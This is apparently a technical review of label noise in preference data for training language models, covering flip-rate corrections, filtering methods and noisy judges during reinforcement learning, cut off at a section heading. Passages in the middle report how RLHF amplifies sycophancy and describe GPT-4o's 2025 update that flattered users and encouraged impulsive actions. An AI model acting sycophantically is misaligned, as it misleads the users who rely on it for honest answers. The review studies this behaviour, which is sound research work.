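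For every pair, most labels are correct, but the average win rate is 56% for the best answer and 59% for the second-best. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels for each pair would therefore rank the second-best answer first, even with unlimited data. Im and Li expect their guarantee to hold for unequal flip rates if the average rate replaces ε. The average in this example is only 27%, so a low average flip rate does not ensure the correct ranking when the flips concentrate on particular answers.

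Systematic bias can distort a reward model without worsening its fit to the labels. Suppose judges perceive each answer's true reward plus a bonus b if the answer agrees with the user. Their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, with the bonus as part of the reward. The reward gaps between answers still add up, which they don't under symmetric flips, and more labels only make the estimate of b more precise. Kim and colleagues argue on similar grounds that collecting more data is unlikely to remove noise from subjective or inconsistent judges.

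A reward bonus for agreeing with the user is realistic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data in which answers that matched a user's views were more likely to win. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with exp(r/β) among the starting model's answers to a prompt, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. When the penalty is strong, it is enough to check whether agreeing answers score higher on average than answers that correct the user.

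Suppose the starting model endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its answers, and endorsement adds 0.5 to an otherwise equal score. The best policy then endorses the claim 29% of the time at β = 1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model endorsed it only once in 10,000 answers, the rate at β = 0.1 would be only 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps of this kind were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried.

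### Experiments that add or remove wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the training labels at random and trained reward models based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows the reward models' accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | HH-RLHF | 68.1 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
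| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 72.6 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | 71.8 | 70.2 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | 83.9 | 69.4 | 60.6 |

Label noise lowered accuracy most for the model trained on Skywork-Reward, the most carefully curated of the three datasets. That model lost 23 points on RewardBench, while the HH-RLHF model lost only 2. A model trained on cleaner data has more accuracy to lose, but the Skywork-Reward model also finished below the HH-RLHF model, so something else must have contributed. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

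*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels at random instead of flipping them, and accuracy fell less. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. A random replacement often favours the right answer by chance, so replacing half the labels makes far fewer than half of them wrong. Shifting the labels systematically to imitate calibration errors left accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. These results concern how judges use the grading scale, so they don't show how much harm a bias towards long or agreeable answers would do.

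Noisy labels can do much damage that doesn't show up in a reward model's accuracy. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF and measured the average margin by which the preferred answer outscored the other. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, while the larger model's margin halved at 33%. The flip formula predicts halving at 25% for small gaps and at a lower percentage for large ones. It assumes unlimited data and a full fit, so results from one pass of training may not match it.

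The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't measure how much the margins shrink. Errors in the test labels also make the losses look smaller. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of HH-RLHF labels are noisy. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5*a*, where *a* is the true accuracy, so any true loss looks half as large.

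Random errors in the labels can produce systematic errors in a reward model's scores. In Wu's experiment, the scores depended more on answer length as flipped labels weakened the true signal. Their correlation with length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. With half flipped, the labels carried no information about quality, but the scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length.

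Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The gain over a random choice shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50% flips. But every noisy reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress.

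The effect of label noise depends on which labels are flipped as well as how many. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller reward model ordered 40% of test pairs differently from the baseline. Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed the order of 23%, and flipping a random 30% changed 20%. Judges do err more on close pairs, but Wu's test exaggerates the pattern because it reversed every label in the group, while a real judge would still get many of them right.

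Label noise also hurts DPO, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 20% to 40%, the DPO model's win rate fell from 80% to 77% to 70% on helpful dialogue, and from 51% to 40% to 29% on summaries. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random flips with flips that favoured shorter answers in a 2.8-billion-parameter model. When length-based flips affected at least 20% of the labels, a loss designed to withstand noise did worse than plain DPO.

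Removing suspect labels appears to help. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on all of HH-RLHF and another on the half of the pairs with the lowest and steadiest loss. The policy trained with the second reward model did better. Some of the improvement may have come from dropping correctly labelled pairs that were hard to learn, and the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of dropping mislabelled pairs.

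### Do more accurate labels make better models?

More accurate labels help, all else equal, but a higher benchmark score for the judge does not reliably lead to a better model after training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses which answers to compare and uses a judge to label the chosen pairs. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the language-model judge Qwen 3 235B, but in early experiments Skywork's labels produced significantly worse fine-tuned models, so the researchers used Qwen.

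They give no figures for the drop and don't explain it. The reward model may have made more errors, or more harmful ones, on the answers in the training pool than on those in the benchmark, which measures only average accuracy on its own answers. The result is a reason not to choose a judge by benchmark score alone, but it is weak evidence for any general rule.

Their main experiments show more clearly that usefulness depends on more than the label. They generated answers with 30 models, chose pairs in several ways, and used each dataset both to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a reward model. The table gives the judge's average scores for the answers, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gains over the same base model. The fine-tuning gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward-model gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

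| Pairs compared | Preferred answer's score | Rejected answer's score | Fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Two answers likely to be best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best and likely worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Large and small Qwen 3 models, no judge | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The last method always labels the larger model's answer the winner. Some of those labels must be wrong, yet they gave the largest fine-tuning gain in the table. They also produced the worst reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety, since every pair came from the same two models. The wide quality gap in the better fine-tuning sets probably also made the correct label easier to identify, so the benefit of informative pairs is mixed with the benefit of lower noise.

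A more accurate reward model also doesn't reliably produce a better policy. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance in a synthetic setting, and reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones.

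*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows theoretically that reinforcement learning improves a policy slowly if the policy's answers all receive nearly the same reward. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give scores so close together that a less accurate model would train the policy faster. This matters for noisy labels because flipped labels shrink score differences before they change the order. The result applies only to gradual training. If a developer just picks the highest-scoring answer from a batch, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small its score differences.

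### User feedback and GPT-4o's sycophancy

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

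Many of those ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked. They were wrong only as measures of the behaviour OpenAI wanted to train, since its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on the same kind of user approval as the new reward signal, so they were likely to share its bias. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not track sycophancy in the evaluations it used to decide on deployment, and it released the update because of the positive results.

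The case does not isolate the effect of biased labels, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. It published no comparison with and without the thumbs-up signal, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

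## Correcting a reward model for noisy labels

A developer who knows how often labels flip can cancel the effect of the flips on average, without knowing which labels are wrong. The correction makes training less stable, and an overestimated flip rate can distort the scores more than the noise did. Flip rates are hard to estimate when they vary from answer to answer, so many methods filter or reweight suspicious labels instead.

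### Cancelling flips with a corrected loss

Take a pair of answers, A and B. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss when the label names A, and ℓ(B) the loss when it names B. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, propose a corrected loss ℓ̃ whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true label. If every label flips with probability ε, ℓ̃ has to satisfy two equations:

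(1 − ε) · ℓ̃(A) + ε · ℓ̃(B) = ℓ(A), for when the true label is A

ε · ℓ̃(A) + (1 − ε) · ℓ̃(B) = ℓ(B), for when the true label is B

Multiplying the top equation by 1 − ε and the bottom one by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(B). Since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, the result is

ℓ̃(A) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(A) − ε · ℓ(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

and ℓ̃(B) is the same with A and B swapped. The recorded label gets a weight above 1, and its opposite gets a negative weight. At ε = 0.2 the weights are 1.33 and −0.33, and at ε = 0.4 they are 3 and −2. Chowdhury and colleagues call the method robust DPO when they apply it to DPO, but the formula works equally well for a reward model.

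For the earlier pair with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the ordinary loss is 0.37 if the label is A and 1.17 if it is B. At ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.44. If the true label is A, 80% of recorded labels are A, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 1.44 = 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss on the true label.

Labels on single answers may have one flip rate for good answers (μ) and another for bad ones (ν). Write ℓ₁ for the loss when the label is "good" and ℓ₀ for the loss when it is "bad". In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues start from the matching pair of equations:

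(1 − μ) · ℓ̃₁ + μ · ℓ̃₀ = ℓ₁

ν · ℓ̃₁ + (1 − ν) · ℓ̃₀ = ℓ₀

The solution is

ℓ̃₁ = [(1 − ν) · ℓ₁ − μ · ℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν)

ℓ̃₀ = [(1 − μ) · ℓ₀ − ν · ℓ₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

The correction requires μ + ν < 1, meaning the judge approves good answers more often than bad ones. The lenient judge from earlier, with μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.43, approved 133 answers out of 100 good and 100 bad ones. Each approval gets a weight of 1.21 on "good" and −0.21 on "bad", while each of the 67 rejections gets 1.91 on "bad" and −0.91 on "good". Across the whole set, the weights on "good" and the weights on "bad" each add up to 100, matching the true counts.

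### The cost in variance

The corrected loss is right on average, but its value for a single label can be far off. For the pair above, it is either 0.10 or 1.44 at ε = 0.2, and either −1.23 or 2.77 at ε = 0.4. Chowdhury and colleagues' variance formula implies a standard deviation of

|ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

which is 0.53 at ε = 0.2 and 1.96 at ε = 0.4, for a loss that averages 0.37 in both cases.

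Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error of the trained policy. In a simplified case where training changes only a language model's last layer, the error is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of labels. Matching the bound for clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy labels, the same factor as for detecting the better answer without a correction. The correction removes the bias but does not recover the information lost to the flips. For policies that train the whole network, the bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data.

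A large model can also exploit the corrected loss. With the logistic loss, ℓ(B) − ℓ(A) is simply the score gap between A and B, so the corrected loss for a label that names A is

ℓ̃(A) = ℓ(A) − ε/(1 − 2ε) · (score of A − score of B)

The extra term adds a constant to the gradient, 0.33 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4, regardless of the size of the gap. If a pair has only one label, the model can keep lowering its loss forever by widening the gap in the recorded direction, even when the label is wrong. The correction therefore relies on the model generalizing across similar pairs, or on a limit to training. Chowdhury and colleagues' proof assumes bounded parameters, which prevents the gap from growing without limit.

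### Label smoothing and forward correction

Label smoothing uses the same ingredients with a plus sign:

loss = (1 − ε) · ℓ(recorded label) + ε · ℓ(opposite label)

DPO with this loss is known as conservative DPO. On a pair with a single label, the loss is lowest when the model gives that label a probability of 1 − ε. At ε = 0.2, this corresponds to a score gap of 1.39, and training narrows any wider gap. Smoothing keeps the gap from growing without limit, as it can under robust DPO, but it does not correct for flipped labels. If the true win rate is 0.90, flips at ε = 0.2 lower the observed rate to 0.74, and smoothing lowers the training target further, to 0.64.

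Forward correction leaves the label unchanged and adds the expected noise to the model's prediction. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label and ε is the rate at which labels are flipped, the loss is −ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. With unlimited data and the right ε, the average loss is lowest at the true win rate, though it does not equal the clean loss.

The table compares the losses when the true and assumed flip rates are both 0.2. The middle column gives the score gap each loss would produce with unlimited data when the true gap is 2.20. The last column gives the size of the gradient for a label to which the model assigns a very low probability.

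| Loss | Fitted gap (true gap 2.20) | Gradient for a label with p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Robust DPO | 2.20 | 1.32 |
| Forward correction | 2.20 | 0.03 |

Robust DPO and forward correction ideally reach the same result, but they treat surprising labels in opposite ways. Robust DPO takes a larger step towards a surprising label than ordinary training does, and relies on correct labels to outweigh the mistakes. Forward correction gives such a label almost no weight because it was probably flipped.

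In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, inversion beat smoothing. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards and flipped 40% of the remaining labels. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.83 for smoothing and 0.99 for inversion (robust DPO), compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO. The score for robust DPO was the same as that of DPO trained on clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the means were 0.87 for smoothing and 0.94 for inversion, compared with 0.78 for the uncorrected method.

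This test was favourable because the task was easy and robust DPO used the exact flip rate. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang et al.) applied both losses to reward models and found much smaller benefits. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the paper's five combinations of training and test data.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4 | 67.8 | 63.4 |
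| Label smoothing | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| Corrected, as in robust DPO | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |

At 40% flips, both methods did worse than no correction. The corrected loss plausibly did worse because of its weights of 3 and −2. Accuracy is also a harsh test of the correction because, under symmetric flips, the scores mostly keep their order without it. In theory, the correction mainly helps by restoring the size of the gaps between scores.

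### When the assumed rate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the developer assumes e. With unlimited data, the corrected loss then gives a win rate of

½ + (p − ½) · (1 − 2ε) / (1 − 2e)

where p is the true win rate. If e is too low, the correction is incomplete. If e is too high, the formula exaggerates every lead and can produce a win rate above 1, which no finite score gap can match. The table shows the fitted gaps when the true gap is 2.20 and the true flip rate is 0.2.

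| Assumed flip rate | Corrected loss | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.3 | Grows without limit | 0.39 |

A developer who is unsure should therefore guess low. Smoothing is less sensitive to the choice, but any value above zero shrinks the gaps.

A developer can easily overestimate the flip rate e, because not every vote for the worse answer is a flip. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 still loses 27% of comparisons when no labels are flipped. If the developer counts those losses as flips and sets e to 0.27, the correction raises the answer's win rate from 73% to 100%.

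Chowdhury and colleagues treat the noise rate as known in their theory and tune it in practice. On Anthropic's dialogue data (HH-RLHF), they tried rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and found that 0.1 worked best, although Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of those labels are noisy. The lower rate may have worked best because much of that noise is ordinary disagreement, or because the extra variance at higher rates outweighs the benefit. At 0.1, robust DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing.

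### Why noisy labels alone do not reveal the flip rates

Suppose a great many judges label the same answer, and 70% of them call it good. At least three explanations fit:

- The judges made no errors, and 70% is the true level of approval.
- The answer is good, and judges reject answers like it 30% of the time (μ = 0.3).
- The answer is bad, and judges approve answers like it 70% of the time (ν = 0.7).

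The earlier noise equation has one observable quantity, P(y = 1), and three unknowns: μ, ν and P(y* = 1). More labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not help identify the correct explanation.

Comparisons have a milder version of the problem. If the flip rate on a pair is symmetric and below one half, a 70% majority identifies the better answer but not how much better it is. The score gap is 0.85 if no labels flipped and 1.61 if 20% did.

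If the flip rates are the same for all answers, a developer can estimate them from a few answers whose quality is obvious. For example, if judges reject 10% of answers that are certainly good, μ is 0.1 for all answers. If the rates vary, the 10% applies only to the obvious answers, which are probably the easiest to judge. The developer then needs either clean labels or an assumption about how judges make errors.

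### CleanRM: flip rates from a few clean labels

CleanRM, the method that Pan and colleagues built, estimates μ(x) and ν(x) for each answer with the help of a small clean set. It works on labels for single answers and has four steps:

1. A small network takes a language model's embedding of the prompt and answer (a list of numbers that represents their meaning) and predicts two flip rates, μ̂ and ν̂.
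2. The predicted rates map each recorded label y back to an estimate of the true label, (y − ν̂) / (1 − μ̂ − ν̂). With μ̂ = 0.1 and ν̂ = 0.43, a "good" label becomes 1.21 and a "bad" one −0.91. If the rates are right, these values average 1 over repeated labels of a good answer and 0 over those of a bad answer.
3. Optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of points, matches the mapped-back examples to the clean ones. A match costs more if the labels differ or the embeddings are far apart. Training adjusts the flip-rate network to lower the total cost.
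4. The reward model then trains on the noisy labels, using the corrected loss with each answer's own μ̂ and ν̂.

The matching step uses the embeddings because, without them, the network could match an answer about cooking to the clean label of an answer about tax law and still reproduce the overall share of good answers.

The corrected loss is unbiased only if the predicted rates are correct. Pan and colleagues prove that the rates converge to the true ones under strong conditions. The clean set must, in particular, contain both good and bad answers very close to every noisy example, which is hard to achieve with a small set. The proof also averages mapped-back labels over repeated judgments of the same answer, but each training example has only one label, and a single "good" label always maps to 1 or more, even if it is wrong.

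To test the method, the researchers converted the scores in three public datasets into good and bad labels, which they treated as clean. They kept 5% of the training data as the clean set and flipped labels in the rest, at rates that depended on another reward model's prediction for each answer. If the training sets were as large as the versions Pan and colleagues audited with Cleanlab, 5% would be about 1,400 clean labels for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

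The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative R² means the model's predictions are worse than always predicting the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one symmetric flip rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
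| Best rival that used clean labels (TrainRef) | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest mean squared error of the more than 20 methods compared, but not the lowest mean absolute error. On HelpSteer, its mean absolute error was 0.163, against 0.076 for the best other method. Squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily, so CleanRM probably makes fewer large mistakes but more small ones.

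Much of the gain came from estimating a flip rate for each answer, which is unsurprising because the simulated flip rates varied by answer. The main comparison does not include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, so it does not show how much the noisy labels added.

On UltraFeedback, the gains from adding clean labels levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. Extra clean labels made almost no difference when 5% of labels were flipped, but a clear difference when 15% were.

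The better reward models also led to safer policies. After 20 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B responded safely to 79% of the harmful requests in HarmBench with CleanRM's reward model, 75% with TrainRef's and 67% with an ordinarily trained one.

For real use, Pan and colleagues suggest getting the clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. If the same judges repeated the annotation, any bias they share would carry over into the clean set, and CleanRM could not identify it as an error.

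### Predicting flips from features

Developers without clean labels can instead assume that label flips depend on observable features. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye et al., 2026) introduces FA-DPO, which models each pair's flip rate as a logistic function of six features: the average and difference of the two answers' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Long answers, for example, may tire annotators and cause more errors.

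FA-DPO puts each pair's estimated flip rate into the forward correction. When the rate is one half, the pair has no effect on training. Above one half, the gradient changes sign, so the pair counts as evidence for the answer the judge rejected. Training starts by warming up the flip model, then alternates between training the flip model and the policy.

In simulations, FA-DPO was much more accurate than losses that assume one flip rate. With 40% of labels flipped, the implicit rewards of Llama 3.1 8B ranked 79% of clean UltraFeedback pairs correctly after FA-DPO, compared with 65% after ordinary DPO, 66% after smoothing and 64% after robust DPO. With the smaller Pythia-1B, FA-DPO scored 71%, ordinary DPO 52% and robust DPO 48%, which is below chance. Robust DPO therefore offers little protection when flips concentrate on certain kinds of pairs.

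Much of FA-DPO's lead is due to the simulation's design. Xu and colleagues computed each pair's flip probability with a logistic model of the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses, and flipped the pair whenever that probability passed 0.8. The flips therefore followed a deterministic rule of roughly the form that FA-DPO was built to find, although the researchers restricted FA-DPO's flip model to the length features. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO raised Pythia-1B's accuracy from 68% to 73%, but the win rate stayed at 67%.

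The identification problem also remains. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges quickly if the preference model is already accurate, but the method is supposed to produce that accurate preference model. If people sincerely prefer shorter answers, a flip model based on length could treat that preference as labeling error.

### Filtering and reweighting labels

Filters remove suspicious labels without estimating a flip rate for each one, though they usually need a rough overall rate. A reward model that filters its own data tends to keep the labels that agree with its existing mistakes. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues train two reward models side by side to reduce this problem. For each batch, each model ranks the pairs by how strongly its scores support the recorded label, then selects the top share for the other model to train on. By default, this share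 is 1 minus the assumed flip rate. In each pass, both models also see the pairs from easy to hard, which keeps their abilities similar.

The two-model filter averaged 76.9% accuracy with no added label flips, 74.2% with 20% flipped and 68.2% with 40% flipped. It beat the ordinary, smoothed and corrected losses at every level. It also beat a version in which one model filtered its own data. Performance was similar whether the filter kept 70% or 90% of the data, or any share in between, so the assumed flip rate need not be exact. But like the Cleanlab audit, the filter can miss a bias that most labels share.

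SelectiveRM, an earlier method from Pan and colleagues, uses optimal transport and needs no clean labels. It matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions, and a match is better when the two answers have similar embeddings and the label agrees with the prediction. The method matches only a chosen share of the data, ideally 1 minus the flip rate, and drops the labels that match worst from the loss. For example, it would probably drop a "good" label on an answer whose close neighbours all have low predicted scores.

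SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308 on HelpSteer and from 0.642 to 0.772 on PKU-SafeRLHF in its own tests. In the CleanRM comparison, it outperformed most methods that had clean labels. It assumes that correct labels agree with their neighbours more than wrong ones do. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail when the noise resembles a real pattern, as a consistently biased judge's labels would.

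Softer methods reduce a label's influence instead of removing it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, assign weights to individual tokens, because a bad answer can contain sound passages. In their example, an answer wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia "as it is the largest city", and only part of that sentence is false. They derive an ideal weight proportional to

exp(−λ · flip rate · gradient size)

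With λ near zero, every token has the same weight, and with a very large λ, the rule becomes a hard filter. Since the flip rate is unknown and the gradient takes a lot of computation, PORT instead ranks the probabilities of all tokens in a batch and gives less weight to positions where the rejected answer's token ranks above the preferred answer's. This substitute had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces.

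With 30% of labels flipped in the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset, Llama 2 7B achieved a win rate of 67.6% with PORT, 64.8% with the best filter, 62.1% with robust DPO and 56.8% with ordinary DPO. On Qwen3-4B, PORT and the best filter were nearly tied. With Zhu and colleagues' settings, the weights can range only from 1.11 to 2.02, so the reweighting is mild. The weights also centre on 1.5 instead of 1, which has much the same effect as raising β by half, so some of the gain may come from a higher effective β rather than the choice of tokens.

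### Hard but correct examples

A common objection is that filters discard hard but correct examples. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe high-loss pairs as "potentially difficult or noisy".

How often a filter is wrong depends on how confident the reward model is. Suppose labels flip at a rate of 20% and the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model gives the recorded label a 1% chance, there is a 96% chance that the label was flipped, and dropping it is sensible. If the model gives the label a 40% chance, the chance of a flip is only 27%, so dropping such labels would be a mistake nearly three times in four. In general, a label is more likely wrong than right only if the model's probability for it is below the flip rate.

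Early in training, the model's probabilities are all close to 50%, so a filter would mostly remove correct labels. Analyzing soft weights under uniform flips, Zhu and colleagues similarly find that reducing a pair's weight near the start removes more clean signal than noise, and that reweighting helps only after the model has separated most clean pairs. A warm-up period is therefore important for any filter.

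Filters can also distort the score gaps between answers. If one answer truly wins 70% of comparisons and the filter removes the other 30% as suspicious, the remaining labels are unanimous, and the reward model will greatly overstate the lead. Forward correction keeps more of the training signal from close pairs. At a flip rate of 0.2, it keeps 55% of the ordinary gradient for a label to which the reward model assigns a 40% probability, and only 3% for a label at 1%.

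Despite the objection, the two-model filter was more accurate than the corrected loss at every noise level tested. But the tests flipped labels at random and measured average accuracy, which could hide losses on rare or difficult questions. For example, if most answers in a dataset correctly give water's boiling point as 100 °C, a filter may remove a correct label that approves 90 °C at 3,000 metres because it conflicts with the labels on similar answers. Sending flagged labels to a trusted judge would preserve such cases but require more annotation.

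## Noisy judges that grade during reinforcement learning

Some developers skip the reward model and have an automatic checker or a language model score each new answer during reinforcement learning. The data are always fresh because the current policy has just written the answers, but the judge's errors affect every update. If the judge consistently misgrades a kind of answer that the policy writes thousands of times, the error pushes the policy in the same direction each time.

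### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. In the earlier notation, ν is the false positive rate and μ is the false negative rate.

Most errors by checkers that compare a final answer with a key are false negatives. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the checker rejects 0.028672 because the key gives the same number as a fraction, 448/15625. On 500 answers to mathematics problems, the paper's rule-based checker made 52 false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model judge made 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. Only some of the 500 answers were wrong, so the judge's false-positive rate ν must have been higher than 168/500, or about 34%.

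The type of error depends on what the judge checks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based checkers accepted 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35–58% in general science. Unit tests for code more often accept wrong programs, because they cover too few cases. Language-model judges usually lean towards accepting answers.

False positives are often more harmful than false negatives because they directly reward wrong answers. If a checker rejects correct answers in one format, the policy can learn to use another and lose little. But if the checker rejects nearly every correct answer in some subject, the policy can't learn that subject.

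### Why random errors preserve the direction of learning

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common training algorithm. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, often eight, and the judge scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

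Let the true reward r* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the flip rates depend only on whether the answer is correct, the earlier noise equation gives its expected score:

ν + (1 − μ − ν) · r*

On average, the judge's reward is a scaled-down, shifted copy of the true reward, and subtracting the group average removes the shift. Suppose half the answers in a large group are correct, μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1. Correct answers score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the group average is 0.45. Before the division, the average advantages are +0.35 and −0.35, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect judge. The noise leaves their signs unchanged and multiplies their size by J = 1 − μ − ν, which is 0.7 here.

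Dividing by the standard deviation makes the shrinkage uneven across prompts. When the policy is right 95% of the time, a perfect judge's scores vary little, so the division greatly enlarges the gap between correct and wrong answers. Judge errors add variation, and the gap falls to 36% of its size under a perfect judge, compared with 70% when the policy is right half the time. Noise therefore weakens learning most on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

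*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in an idealised model of GRPO that the sign of J determines whether training improves accuracy. If J is positive, accuracy rises towards 100%, and noise only slows it down. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificially flipped scores, accuracy switched between rising and falling at J = 0, as predicted.

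The kind of error still matters when J is the same. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without noise. Rad and colleagues' formula suggests that this is because false positives have more chances to occur when most answers are wrong, so they add more variation to the scores.

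Full recovery also requires training without a KL penalty. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with a fixed penalty, noisy scores lower the final accuracy however long training lasts, because noise shrinks the reward but not the penalty. For example, if the starting model is right 20% of the time, β is 0.2 and there is no division by the standard deviation, the best policy is right 97% of the time under a perfect judge but 89% when J is 0.7.

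Errors do less harm if they affect a whole group at once. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and flipped 10% of test results in different patterns. The table gives the best average score on held-out problems, measured with the correct test results. The model scored 0.487 before training.

| What flips together | Best score |
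|---|---|
| Nothing (no noise) | 0.900 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 |
| One test's results for the whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 |
| Each result separately | 0.854 |

Flipping all the results in a group reverses every advantage in it. At a 10% flip rate, this affects only one group in ten, and the average advantage keeps exactly 80% of its size. If each answer flips separately at the same rate, 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flipped answer. Most of the noisy settings had only two training runs, so the exact differences are uncertain. The flips were also redrawn each time a problem came up, so the experiment does not cover a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

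### Errors that depend on style, and groups with equal scores

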